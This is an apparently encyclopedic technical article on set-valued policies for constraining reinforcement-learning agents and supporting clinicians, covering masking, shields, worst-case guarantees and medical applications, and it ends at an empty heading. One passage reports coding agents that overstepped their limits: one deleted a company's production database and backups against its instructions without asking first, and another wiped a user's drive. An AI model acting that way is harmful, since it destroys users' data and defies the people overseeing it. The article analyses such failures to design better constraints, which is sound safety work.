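# Set-valued policies: constraining an AI agent to a permitted set of actions in each state

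## What a set-valued policy is and the two ways it can fail

A set-valued policy assigns a set of permitted actions to every situation an agent can encounter, and leaves the choice among them open. It is a variation on the ordinary policy used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. An ordinary policy picks one action for each situation, or draws one at random with fixed probabilities. Designers of decision-support systems use sets so that a doctor or a pilot keeps some room for judgement. Safety engineers use them to restrict a robot, or a program that runs commands on somebody's computer, to the permitted actions.

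The idea goes by several names. Milani Fard and Pineau (2011) called it a "non-deterministic policy" in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) kept the definition but changed the name to "set-valued" because the map from situations to sets is not random. Researchers who study the automatic construction of controllers usually say "multi-strategy" or "permissive policy".

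### States, actions and values

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. One example is a software agent that has to free space on a company's disk.

- A *state* $s \in S$ is everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next, such as which files sit on the disk.
- An *action* $a \in A(s)$ is something the agent can do in that state; it leads to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$, whatever the earlier history was.
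- A *reward* $r_t$ is the number the agent receives at step $t$, with mean $\bar R(s,a)$; here it measures space freed.
- The *discount factor* $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, shrinks rewards that come later, so that the total the agent tries to maximise is the return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$.

Two kinds of value follow. The state value is the return to expect from state $s$ onwards under a policy $\pi$:

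$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

The action value is the return to expect from taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \bar R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

$V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the best achievable versions of $V$ and $Q$, and $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$. In every state, an optimal policy takes an action that attains this maximum.

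### From one action to a set

A set-valued policy $C$ gives each state $s$ a non-empty set of permitted actions $C(s) \subseteq A(s)$. The set must be non-empty because an agent always does something, even if it only waits, and waiting is an action that somebody has to put in the set. Clinical work can relax this requirement. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) allows an empty set of treatments but interprets it as leaving the whole decision to the doctor, which makes "nothing recommended" equivalent to "everything permitted". That interpretation would be disastrous for constraining an AI agent, because an empty set would remove every restriction in that state.

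A policy is compliant if it always picks an action from the permitted set. The term comes from *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015), which calls a multi-strategy sound if every strategy that complies with it meets the specification. With three permitted actions in each of ten states, this condition covers $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ compliant policies that never randomise, plus those that do.

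A set-valued policy doesn't assign probabilities to the actions it permits, unlike a stochastic policy. People sometimes confuse the two because both leave more than one action possible. If a stochastic policy clears the cache 99 times in 100 and deletes the backups once, its behaviour is fully specified and its value is a single number. Under the set {clear the cache, delete the backups}, an agent that deletes the backups every time still complies.

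So a set has no defined value until one assumes how actions are picked from it. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues represent this assumption as a separate "choice function", which takes the set and the patient and returns a probability for each permitted treatment. One version gives every permitted treatment the same probability; another uses the frequencies with which doctors chose those treatments in the past. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) uses the value of the best policy that stays inside the set. Milani Fard and Pineau use the worst-case value, which is the expected return if the least valuable permitted action is chosen every time.

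### Ways to fill the set

The narrowest principle is to permit only the actions tied for the highest value, $C(s) = \{a : Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s)\}$. Exact ties are rare when the values are estimated from data, so Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues use a statistical version. They compute lower and upper confidence bounds for the outcome of each treatment, then keep every treatment whose upper bound is at least the highest lower bound. When data are scarce, the bounds are wide and the set grows.

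A margin deliberately permits more actions by admitting every action whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, either in absolute terms, $Q^*(s,a) \ge V^*(s) - \varepsilon$, or as a proportion, $Q^*(s,a) \ge (1-\varepsilon)V^*(s)$. Tang and colleagues argue for the proportional margin in medicine, because losing five percentage points of survival matters little to a patient with a 95% chance but halves the chance of a patient at 10%. They also warn that neither margin guarantees a near-optimal result over a whole course of treatment, because $Q^*$ is the value of an action followed by optimal choices at every later step, and a compliant policy need not make those choices.

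Another approach ignores value and limits harm. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) marks certain states as bad and calls a policy safe if the probability of ever reaching one from the start is at most a safety threshold $\nu$. This condition applies to the whole course of action, and it is hard to turn into a set of permitted actions for each state because two actions that are each tolerable alone can together raise the probability above $\nu$.

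A written rule such as "Delete nothing outside the cache folder" divides actions into permitted and forbidden without using numbers. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) expresses this division as a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if a verification procedure has proved action $a$ safe in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The permitted set in a state contains every action for which the function equals 1.

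### Two ways to hold the agent to the set

There are two ways to keep an agent within its permitted set. One is to show it only the permitted actions, which is called action masking in reinforcement learning. The other is to let the agent propose any action, check it with a component called a shield, and replace it if it falls outside the set.

The choice affects behaviour even when the set is the same. Suppose an agent's own policy puts probability 0.5 on deleting the backups, 0.3 on clearing the cache, and 0.1 each on compressing logs and asking the owner, and suppose only the deletion is forbidden. Masking rescales what is left:

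$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in C(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)}$$

This gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A shield that substitutes "ask the owner" for every forbidden proposal gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so an agent that mostly cleaned up by itself now mostly asks. Krasowski and colleagues describe two other substitutes, a random draw from the permitted set and the permitted action closest to the proposal. The second requires a measure of distance, which works for steering angles, but it is hard to say which permitted action is closest to deleting a backup.

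Masking requires knowing all, or at least many, of the permitted actions in advance. A shield needs only to judge the action the agent proposes and have a safe fallback, so it suits an agent that writes free-form commands nobody could list. The two are formally close, and Heck and colleagues convert a shield into a mask by offering the agent exactly those choices that the shield would have left unchanged. In training, though, Krasowski and colleagues point out that a fixed fallback makes the agent explore the fallback too often, whereas masking only narrows where it explores. In their benchmark, replacing disallowed actions still did better than masking on average across five learning algorithms. The benchmark covered two simulated control tasks, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor, so I would not assume the ranking holds for very different agents.

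A set-valued policy can also limit a person's choices. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) describes a study in which 1,600 participants fought a simulated wildfire by choosing which burning tile to treat. An AI agent scored the tiles, and the game faded out and disabled those too far below the top score. Participants with this support did about 30% better than those without it. They also did over 2% better than the AI agent alone, so their own choices among the remaining tiles improved the result.

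An instruction does not block actions the way a mask or a shield does. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them. Nothing outside the agent enforced those instructions. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs) reports that the agent's access token carried broad permissions and that the hosting provider's interface accepted the deletion, including the backups, without requiring confirmation. The token and the interface permitted a far larger set of actions than the instructions did.

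### An agent that must free disk space

Now put numbers on the disk agent. Its reward counts space freed and nothing else, and in the current state it has four actions:

| Action | $Q^*$ | What the reward leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the cache | 10 | Nothing of importance |
| Delete the only backups | 10 | The company can no longer recover from a failure |
| Compress the logs | 9.5 | Nothing of importance |
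| Ask the owner what can go | 8 | The owner knows which files matter |

Asking scores lowest because the space arrives later, after the owner has replied, and discounting shrinks it.

The tie set is {clear the cache, delete the backups}, which contains the one harmful action and omits the question. A margin of 5% lowers the cut-off to 9.5 and adds the compression. A margin of 20% lowers it to 8 and adds the question, but the set then contains all four actions. Because the deletion is already in the tie set, every margin wide enough to include the question also includes the deletion.

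The usual measures of a set's value do not reveal the problem. With a 20% margin, the worst case under this reward is that the agent asks a question, which has a value of 8. The average value under a uniform choice is 9.375.

The reward is badly designed, but rewards that omit something important are common, and set-valued policies exist partly because of them. Tang and colleagues note that medical researchers often use survival as the reward because it is clear and easy to measure. Several doses of a drug then look equivalent, although the largest may have severe side effects. Tang and colleagues leave the choice to a clinician, who sees the whole set and knows about side effects. If an agent instead chooses by the same reward that produced the tie, it has no basis for choosing the cache over the backups.

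Real deletions have messier causes than a tie. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, a user reported that Google's coding tool Antigravity, while trying to clear a project's cache, ran a command that removed his entire D: drive. That looks like a mistake about the target, but it also shows why it matters what counts as one action. If the permitted set contains "remove a folder", it allows the agent to remove either the cache or the whole drive. To allow only the first, the set has to distinguish commands by the folder they name. The PocketOS case is closer to the example. By the agent's own account, which the company's founder published, it deleted a storage volume on a guess while trying to fix a credential problem. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but the agent could have asked first and did not.

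### Why no margin solves it

The trouble is general. Let $f(s,a)$ be any score and let the permitted set be everything at or above a cut-off $\tau$:

$$C_\tau(s) = \{a : f(s,a) \ge \tau\}$$

Lowering the cut-off can add actions and can never remove one, so the sets are nested, each inside the next. Call $N$ the actions the task or its safety needs in this state and $H$ the harmful ones. To admit all of $N$, the cut-off must be no higher than the lowest score in $N$. To keep out all of $H$, it must lie above the highest score in $H$. Both are possible only if

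$$\min_{a \in N} f(s,a) > \max_{a \in H} f(s,a)$$

Every needed action must score higher than every harmful one. On the disk, the lowest score of a needed action is 8 and the highest score of a harmful action is 10, so the condition fails. Tuning the cut-off separately for each state does not help, because the condition fails within a single state.

A cut-off can produce only a few of the possible sets. Straitouri and colleagues observe that with $m$ actions their method can produce only $m$ different sets: the top action, the top two, and so on down the ranking. Four actions have 15 non-empty subsets. In the disk example, where two actions tie, a cut-off can produce only three of these, and {clear the cache, compress the logs, ask the owner} is not among them.

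A different score does help. Subtracting a penalty of 5 for losing the backups lowers the deletion's score to 5, and the 20% margin then gives exactly the intended set. Any penalty above 2 would work. A designer who can choose any score can use a cut-off to produce any set. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* keeps its learned score fixed for a related reason, since a freely chosen score could trivially single out one optimal action in each state. The nesting condition therefore constrains a designer only to the extent that the score comes from somewhere else, such as a reward or a data set. A designer who knows enough to set the penalty for lost backups could instead have written a rule against deleting them.

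A bound on harm is also a cut-off on a score, with probability of harm in place of value, and the same condition applies to it. Which actions it excludes depends on which states count as bad. If the bad state is "no backup exists", the deletion is certain to reach it, so any threshold below 1 excludes the deletion. If the bad state is "the company has lost its data for good", the deletion leads to it only if the disk also fails, say with probability 0.02, so a threshold of 0.05 permits the deletion. Requiring both high value and low harm can separate actions that neither score separates alone, but there may be no action that meets both requirements, which leaves no permitted set.

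### Over-blocking, over-permitting and leakage

The tie set fails in both ways. It over-blocks, meaning that it forbids an action the task or its safety needs, because it leaves out the question to the owner. It also over-permits by allowing a harmful action, the deletion. If a designer only moves a cut-off, reducing one kind of failure risks increasing the other.

Over-blocking can look like caution. By design, the verification procedures that Krasowski and colleagues survey never certify an unsafe action, but they may fail to certify a safe one, and the agent then can't take it. Heck and colleagues note that the older kind of shield blocks any action with even a tiny probability of later leading to a bad state, which in some systems rules out most actions. In the disk example, such a shield might forbid clearing the cache because somebody could have left a needed file there.

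Over-permitting can happen even when no single action is bad. Suppose the agent has the set that looked right, {clear the cache, compress the logs, ask the owner}, and can choose where the compressed logs go. If it compresses them into the cache folder, replacing the originals, and then clears the cache, it destroys the logs using only permitted actions.

Leakage measures this kind of failure. It is the most that a compliant policy can achieve for a goal other than the intended one, and one computes it by optimising for that other goal within the permitted sets. If the other goal is to leave the company without backups, and success is measured as a probability, the tie set has a leakage of 1, the same as with no constraint, because it permits the deletion. The set of three has a leakage of 0 for that goal, provided none of its actions can affect the backups. If the goal is to destroy the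 logs, the set of three has a leakage of 1, because the agent can destroy them through the cache folder.

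## Near-optimal treatment options with a worst-case guarantee

A margin on $Q^*$ lets a doctor settle for slightly less at every step, and these losses compound over a course of treatment. If the doctor gives up 5% of what is still achievable at each of ten steps, about 60% of the best result remains. Milani Fard and Pineau therefore required the expected result of the whole course to stay close to the best possible one, whichever permitted treatments the doctor picks. *MDPs with Non-Deterministic Policies* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2008) had already set out the definitions and algorithms, and the 2011 article added a study with human subjects.

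They give two reasons for offering the doctor a choice. Several treatments may do almost equally well, so the doctor can decide by side effects, cost or the patient's wishes, which the model leaves out. There may also be too little data to show which treatment is best. Their algorithms address only the first case and assume that the transition probabilities and rewards are known. Learning the sets directly from records, without such a model, is a separate problem.

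### The worst-case value

For a set-valued policy $C$, the worst-case value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q^{C}(s,a) = \bar R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \min_{a' \in C(s')} Q^{C}(s',a')$$

and the worst-case value of the state is $V^{C}(s) = \min_{a \in C(s)} Q^{C}(s,a)$. The equation for $Q^*$ looks the same except that it has a maximum over all actions where this one has a minimum over the permitted ones. "Worst case" refers to the choices and not to luck. The sum still averages over chance outcomes, so an individual patient can do much worse than $V^C$.

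Solving an altered decision problem gives $Q^C$ with its sign reversed. The altered problem has the same states and transition probabilities, but it offers only the permitted actions and reverses the sign of every reward. An agent that maximises its return in this problem therefore picks the permitted actions that are worst in the original one. Any standard method for finding an optimal policy can solve it, so evaluating a set takes about as much computation as solving one ordinary decision problem, however many compliant policies the set contains.

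Milani Fard and Pineau call a set-valued policy $\varepsilon$-optimal if

$$V^{C}(s) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,V^*(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The bound applies in every state, so a doctor who takes over a patient halfway through treatment has the same guarantee for the rest of it. Because the margin is a proportion, it works only when values are not negative. If the best achievable value were −10, the bound would be −9.5, which no policy could reach. For problems with negative values, an additive margin works instead.

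Permitting another action never raises the worst-case value, because the action that gave the old minimum is still permitted. Any drop propagates back through the recursion to every state from which the agent can reach the changed one. If a set breaks the bound, so does every set that contains it, and an algorithm can discard them all at once.

### Permissions that are acceptable only one at a time

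An agent passes through two states, A and B, with no discounting. In A it collects a reward of 5 or 1 and moves to B, where it collects 95 or 91 and stops. The best total is 100. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the worst-case total must be at least 95 from A and at least 90.25 from B.

| Permitted in A | Permitted in B | Worst case from A |
|---|---|---|
| {5} | {95} | 100 |
| {5, 1} | {95} | 96 |
| {5} | {95, 91} | 96 |
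| {5, 1} | {95, 91} | 92 |

The policies in the second and third rows are both maximal because each meets the bound but would break it if the one remaining action were added. Their union is the policy in the fourth row, which doesn't meet the bound. So whether the lower reward in A is acceptable depends on what the designer allows in B.

A plain 5% margin on $Q^*$ does not account for this. Taking 1 in A has a $Q^*$ of 96, which is calculated as if 95 follows, and 91 in B is above the threshold of 90.25 there. The margin permits both lower actions, so the total can fall to 92. The same could happen in a hospital where one department lists the options for the first step and another lists those for the second, each assuming the best possible continuation.

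Milani Fard and Pineau illustrate the point with three successive decisions. The rewards are 0 or −3 for each of the first two, and 100 or 99 for the third. At the same 5%, the doctor may have either −3 option along with the 99, but not both −3 options. The difficulty also arises with safety guarantees. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) computes, for each stage of a process, the actions that keep it within safe limits with high probability, and warns that choosing independently from these sets need not preserve the guarantee over several steps. Heck and colleagues face the same problem when they bound the probability of harm.

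Whether the fourth row is within the margin also depends on who is choosing. Someone who picks at random in both states averages 3 in A and 93 in B, a total of 96, which is within the margin. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues, who study single treatment decisions, prove that the value under random choice is a lower bound on the real value as long as the experts choose better than chance. That assumption is reasonable for a competent doctor, and insisting on the worst case then forbids more than necessary. But the worst-case bound holds for any chooser, including one who takes the lower reward every time.

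### A rule that can be checked state by state

Because permissions interact, checking a set exactly means evaluating all of it. Milani Fard and Pineau also give a stricter test that treats each action separately. It permits action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\bar R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,(1-\varepsilon)V^*(s') \ge (1-\varepsilon)V^*(s)$$

The left-hand side is the total if later choices use up the whole margin. If that total is still high enough, the action is acceptable whatever the designer permits elsewhere under the same rule. The test doesn't depend on which other actions are permitted, so exactly one largest set passes it, called the conservative policy.

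In the example, the action worth 5 in state A passes because 5 + 90.25 = 95.25, which is above the threshold of 95. The action worth 1 fails because its total is 91.25. Both actions in state B pass. The third row of the table shows the conservative policy.

Rearranging the inequality shows how strict it is:

$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,\bar R(s,a)$$

The rule allows a loss proportional to the action's immediate reward, so an action that earns nothing now is permitted only if it ties with the best. In a task that gives a reward only on completion, the rule therefore permits only actions tied for best until the final step.

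This matters for the disk agent because asking the owner a question frees no space immediately. Asking is worth 8 against a best value of 10, but the conservative rule forbids it at every margin below 100%. The same rule allows deleting the backups, which ties for the best value. The slightly looser exact bound can allow the question at a 20% margin, but only if the agent must then act optimally in every later state, because asking uses up the whole margin. This bound also allows the deletion.

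A maximal set does not always include the conservative policy, although Milani Fard and Pineau remark that it does. In the two-state example, the set in the second row is maximal but lacks the 91 action in B, which the conservative policy permits. Adding that action lowers the worst case to 92. In their own three-step example, both maximal sets do contain the conservative policy. The mistake affects one of their two algorithms.

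### Finding the largest set

A designer needs a criterion for choosing among several maximal sets. Milani Fard and Pineau maximise the total number of permissions, $\sum_s |C(s)|$, because they think doctors are more likely to accept a system that leaves them more options. They mention alternatives, such as the sum of the logarithms of the set sizes, which favours an even spread. Four options in one state and one in the next count the same as three and two under the first criterion, but the sum of logarithms is higher for three and two because they allow six combinations rather than four.

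Counting permitted actions can lead to over-blocking, because each action counts as one whether or not the task needs it. Suppose A had two actions worth 1, such as two doses of the same drug. The largest set would then permit all three actions in A and only the action worth 95 in B, for a total of four. The doctor would lose an option in B because one action in A was split into near-copies. Later work on controllers assigns a penalty to each forbidden action, which lets the designer specify which ones matter.

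The first algorithm is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here $x(s,a)$ equals 1 if the set permits action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\max_{V,x}\; \mu^{T}V + (V_{\max}-V_{\min})\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)$$

subject to

$$V(s) \ge (1-\varepsilon)V^*(s), \qquad \sum_a x(s,a) \ge 1 \qquad \text{for every } s,$$

$$V(s) \le \bar R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big] + V_{\max}\,(1-x(s,a)) \qquad \text{for every } s, a$$

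The first constraint is the performance bound, and the second keeps every set non-empty. In the third, $\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$ is the average value of the next state, and permitting an action limits $V(s)$ to at most what that action yields. Forbidding the action adds $V_{\max}$, an upper limit on any return, so the constraint no longer restricts $V(s)$. In the objective, $\mu$ weights the possible starting states. One extra permission outweighs any possible fall in $\mu^T V$, so the solver never accepts fewer permissions in exchange for a higher value. In the two-state example, permitting both lower actions limits $V(B)$ to at most 91 and $V(A)$ to at most 92, which violates the requirement that $V(A)$ be at least 95.

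A general-purpose solver may have to consider all $2^{|S||A|}$ combinations of permissions, a number that doubles with each additional state-action pair. Milani Fard and Pineau could not determine how hard the problem is in principle, but they suspected that it is NP-complete, which would mean that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time.

The second algorithm lists all state-action pairs and searches for larger acceptable sets, starting from the conservative policy. It adds a pair, recomputes the worst case, and continues from the enlarged set with the pairs further down the list. When a set breaks the bound, the search abandons that branch, because adding more permissions cannot fix the violation. The running time grows as $(|S||A|)^d$, where $d$ is the number of permissions the largest acceptable set has beyond those in the conservative policy. This can still be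 exponential, but it is manageable when the margin is narrow and $d$ is small.

The false remark matters when two actions are worth 1 in A. The conservative policy then has three permissions and no more can be added, so the search stops at three and misses the set of four. The mixed-integer program would find the larger set, and so would the search if it started from the single best action in each state. The guarantee still holds because the search checks the worst case of every set it builds, but a doctor may get fewer options than the margin allows.

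If no state can recur, as in a treatment limited to a few steps, adding an action changes the worst case only in earlier states. The ranking of actions within each state therefore stays fixed, and the search only has to try the best excluded action in each state. The exponent in the search time is then the number of states instead of the number of state-action pairs.

Milani Fard and Pineau timed both algorithms on small random problems. In one with five states and four actions, the largest set had five permissions at a margin of 0, six at 1%, seven at 2% and eight at 3%. The running time of both algorithms grew exponentially with the number of state-action pairs, though more slowly for the search. Widening the margin slowed the search but had little effect on the program's running time. In the 2008 version, they also added random noise to the rewards at a margin of 2% and found that the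 sets changed somewhat but not drastically, even when the noise was about as large as the rewards.

### Options for patients with depression

A realistic test used data from STAR\*D, a large American trial of treatments for depression. The trial, described in *Examining the Impact of Patient-Reported Hope for Improvement and Patient Satisfaction*, enrolled 4,041 outpatients and started all of them on the antidepressant citalopram. Those who did not recover moved on to a second step and, if necessary, a third and fourth. To resemble ordinary practice, the trial let patients choose between several strategies, such as switching treatments or adding one to the citalopram. A system that prescribed a single treatment would remove that choice.

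Milani Fard and Pineau described a patient by two facts: the treatment step, from one to four, and the quartile into which the patient's score on a symptom questionnaire fell. With 19 treatments, this gives 4 × 4 × 19 = 304 state-action pairs. The reward was 1 for remission at any step and 0 otherwise, and they estimated all probabilities by counting what had happened to patients in the trial. The mixed-integer program could not handle a problem of this size, but the search could. For the second step it produced these options:

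| Symptom score | No margin | Added at 1% | Added at 1.5% | Added at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5, below 9 | Cognitive therapy | None | Sertraline | Bupropion; citalopram with buspirone |
| 9 to below 12 | Citalopram with bupropion | None | Citalopram with cognitive therapy | None |
| 12 to below 16 | Venlafaxine | None | Citalopram with buspirone | Cognitive therapy |
| 16 to 27 | Cognitive therapy | Citalopram with cognitive therapy | None | None |

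The four groups have 4, 5, 8 and 11 options. The search took 1.4 seconds with no margin, 3.5 seconds at 1%, 12.3 seconds at 1.5% and 118.7 seconds, nearly ten times as long, at 2%.

The right margin can't be determined from the data. Milani Fard and Pineau suggest that a doctor keep the whole table at hand, using the columns for narrow margins when relying on the system and those for wide margins when relying on her own judgement. That works well here because each wider margin only adds treatments, but in other problems a wider margin can also remove options. Suppose that, in the two-state example, A has two actions worth 1 and the lower reward in B is raised to 92.5. At a 3% margin, the largest set permits the action worth 92.5 in B and nothing below 5 in A. At 4%, it permits both actions worth 1 in A but drops the one worth 92.5 in B.

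The margins are also small compared with the sampling error. The trial's published analysis of one second-step comparison included 279 patients who added bupropion to citalopram. If 30% of them had recovered, the standard error of that rate would be about 2.7 percentage points, while a 2% margin on a 30% chance is 0.6 points. Dividing the patients further by severity makes the estimates even less precise, so some treatments were probably included in the table or left out by chance. The guarantee is exact for the estimated model, but how well it holds for real patients depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

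The trial itself is also disputed. *Restoring STAR\*D*, a reanalysis of its patient-level data, concludes that many of the published findings differ from what the original protocol would have produced. In the comparison above, it excludes 63 of the 279 patients on bupropion and 61 of the 286 on buspirone because their symptom scores at the start of the first or second step were too low or missing. A model estimated from the same records without these exclusions would have the same problem.

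### Hints in a Wikipedia game

Experiments with doctors are expensive, so Milani Fard and Pineau tested their sets on an online game that anybody could play. The player receives a target word and has ten clicks to reach as many Wikipedia pages containing it as possible. When the player clicks a word, the game searches for that word together with a keyword from the current page and opens one of the top eight results at random.

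To model the game, they sorted the pages of a small edition of Wikipedia into 20 topics, which became the states. Each topic had a list of 20 typical keywords, and clicking a word from one of these lists counted as an action. They estimated the model from 200,000 transitions collected by a program that clicked at random.

The experiment then compared three kinds of player. The computer followed the model's optimal policy, clicking a random word from the recommended list. One group of people played unaided, and another group saw highlights on the words in a set-valued policy with a 10% margin. The table gives the average number of target pages reached, with the number of people in brackets. The computer's figures are averages over 1,000 runs.

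| Target word | Computer | People alone | People with hints | p-value, hints against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 (86) | 2.63 (86) | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 (67) | 5.61 (97) | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 (98) | 4.39 (83) | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 (92) | 3.42 (123) | 0.46 |

For the first three words, people with hints reached between 15% and 36% more pages than people without, and they also beat the computer. For "animal", the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. Milani Fard and Pineau point out that the computer did badly on that word, which suggests that the model behind the hints was poor. People with hints also played faster on every word except "book".

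The evidence is encouraging but not strong. After a standard correction for running four tests (Holm's), the results for "marriage" and "book" remain significant, but the result for "military" does not. Three other target words had too few players to report results. More importantly, nobody played with only the optimal action highlighted, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit came from the set or would have come from any sensible hint.

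### From helping people to constraining machines

The highlighted words in the Wikipedia experiment were advice that players could ignore by clicking anything else on the page, so the experiment doesn't test a constraint.

Other experiments have required people to choose from the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), people assigned items to categories using a short list of candidates. They did better when the system accepted only answers from the list than when it also offered "Other". In the wildfire game that Straitouri and colleagues ran, players also had to stay inside the set, and they did best with a narrow one, at a margin of roughly 0.1 on a scale where 0 allows only the AI agent's first choice and 1 allows every action. Restricting people can evidently help them more than advising them, at least in tasks where they are poor judges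 of when to depart from the advice.

How much a machine would gain from the set depends on whether it has useful knowledge that the model lacks. A person playing the Wikipedia game knows what the words mean, which the 20-topic model doesn't capture. The set removes bad options, and the person uses that knowledge to choose among the rest. An agent that already maximises the model's reward has nothing to add, and a constraint can never raise its return, because the best policy inside the set is at most as good as the best policy overall. A language model choosing from a set computed by a much cruder model is more like the person and might benefit in the same way, but none of these studies tested this.

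The costs of restricting people's options also carry over only partly to software agents. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) examines cases in which a person would have answered correctly alone but fails with the system because its binding set leaves out the right answer. Such over-blocking would affect a machine just as much. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 participants supervise simulated delivery drones and choose between one, two, four or six actions in an emergency. The correct action was always available, so those with a single option made no wrong choices, but they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and both effects grew over time. There is no obvious reason to expect a software agent to lose motivation in this way.

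The largest difference is in what the chooser wants. The wildfire players earned a bonus for good scores, and none had a reason to let the forest burn. Their results are averages over cooperative people, so they don't limit how badly an agent with another goal could do. The worst-case value does, because it is calculated by assuming that the chooser wants the lowest return. Milani Fard and Pineau's mathematics is therefore more relevant to constraining a machine than their experiment is.

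However, the limit applies only to the reward in the model. With a 2% margin, an AI agent treating depression could not reduce the estimated chance of remission below 98% of the best achievable, whatever its goal. It could still give every patient the most expensive permitted treatment, or the one with the worst side effects.

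## Treatment sets learned from patient records

Milani Fard and Pineau's algorithms require a table of transition probabilities, which no hospital has. Hospitals do keep records of treatments and patient outcomes. In 2020, Tang and colleagues introduced an early algorithm that learns a set-valued policy directly from experience, without this table. It keeps the worst-case bound of the earlier work but applies a rule to each action instead of searching over whole policies.

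### The near-greedy rule

The rule permits

$$C(s) = \{a : Q^{C}(s,a) \ge (1-\varepsilon)V^*(s)\}$$

The set includes an action if the action's value reaches the threshold even when every later choice is the worst one the set allows. This makes the rule stricter than a plain margin on $Q^*$ and more lenient than the conservative rule.

In the earlier two-state example, with its 5% margin, the near-greedy and conservative rules give different results if the lower reward in A is 4.5 instead of 1. Both actions in B are permitted, and the worse one yields 91. The near-greedy rule permits the lower-reward action in A because it is worth 4.5 + 91 = 95.5, above the threshold of 95. The conservative rule uses 90.25 in place of 91, so the total is 4.5 + 90.25 = 94.75 and the action is forbidden. With the original reward of 1, both rules forbid it.

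The definition is circular, since $C$ appears on both sides. If the process never returns to an earlier state, one can solve for the last states first and work backwards. This order uses as much of the margin as possible in later states and leaves only the remainder for earlier ones, though a doctor might well prefer to have the choice at the first appointment.

Without a model, the algorithm estimates $Q^C$ by temporal-difference learning, which corrects the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next. It needs $V^*$ beforehand, and ordinary Q-learning can supply that. All estimates start at zero, and each step of experience changes one of them:

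1. In state $s$, take an action $a$, sometimes at random so as to explore, and observe the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. List the actions in $s'$ whose current estimates reach $(1-\varepsilon)V^*(s')$.
3. If the list has any entries, set the target to $r$ plus $\gamma$ times the lowest estimate on the list.
4. If the list is empty, set the target to $r$ plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate of any action in $s'$, as ordinary Q-learning does.
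5. Move $Q(s,a)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the target.

Early in training, no action's estimate reaches the threshold, and step 4 lets the estimates grow until one does. The algorithm cannot explore when it learns from patient records, so it replays recorded cases.

### When a state can recur

Tang and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative and no state can recur, exactly one set satisfies the rule and the algorithm converges to it. Convergence also requires the algorithm to keep updating every state-action pair, with step sizes that shrink at the usual rate. The proof works backward through the states. If every later state meets its bound, the best action in the current state meets the current state's bound, so the set is never empty. No action below the threshold can enter the set. These results assume $V^*$ is known. If the estimate of $V^*$ is too low, so is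 the threshold, and the set can include actions that violate the true bound.

With loops, there may be no solution. In their counterexample, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the margin is 20%. The agent moves from state 1 to state 2, where it can finish for a reward of 1 or go back to state 1. The threshold in state 2 is 0.8. If the set forbids going back, going back once delays the reward by two steps and is worth 0.81, so the rule permits it. If the set permits going back, the agent can do so forever, which is worth 0, so the rule forbids it.

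Asking the owner raises the same difficulty for the disk agent. One question barely delays the work, but an agent that may always ask another can delay it forever. Tang and colleagues suggest including the number of visits in the state, so that no state recurs. In the counterexample, with a fixed limit on visits, the rule would then permit going back on every other visit. This respects the bound but would look strange to users.

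The simulations fit the theory. In a chain of five states with four actions each, the rule permitted an average of 2.75 actions per state at a 5% margin, as many as the exact mixed-integer program. At a 3% margin, the rule permitted an average of 2 and the program 2.25. When half the actions led backwards, the rule matched the program at margins up to 10% but did not converge at 20%, although an acceptable set existed.

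FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent must cross an 8 × 8 grid without falling into the water, shows why the rule accounts for later choices. A plain margin on $Q^*$ violated the bound at margins below 4% and produced only slightly larger sets. At wide margins, its worst-case value fell below 10% of the best value. The conservative rule found no alternatives in any state, as expected when almost all the reward comes at the end.

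### Sepsis in intensive care

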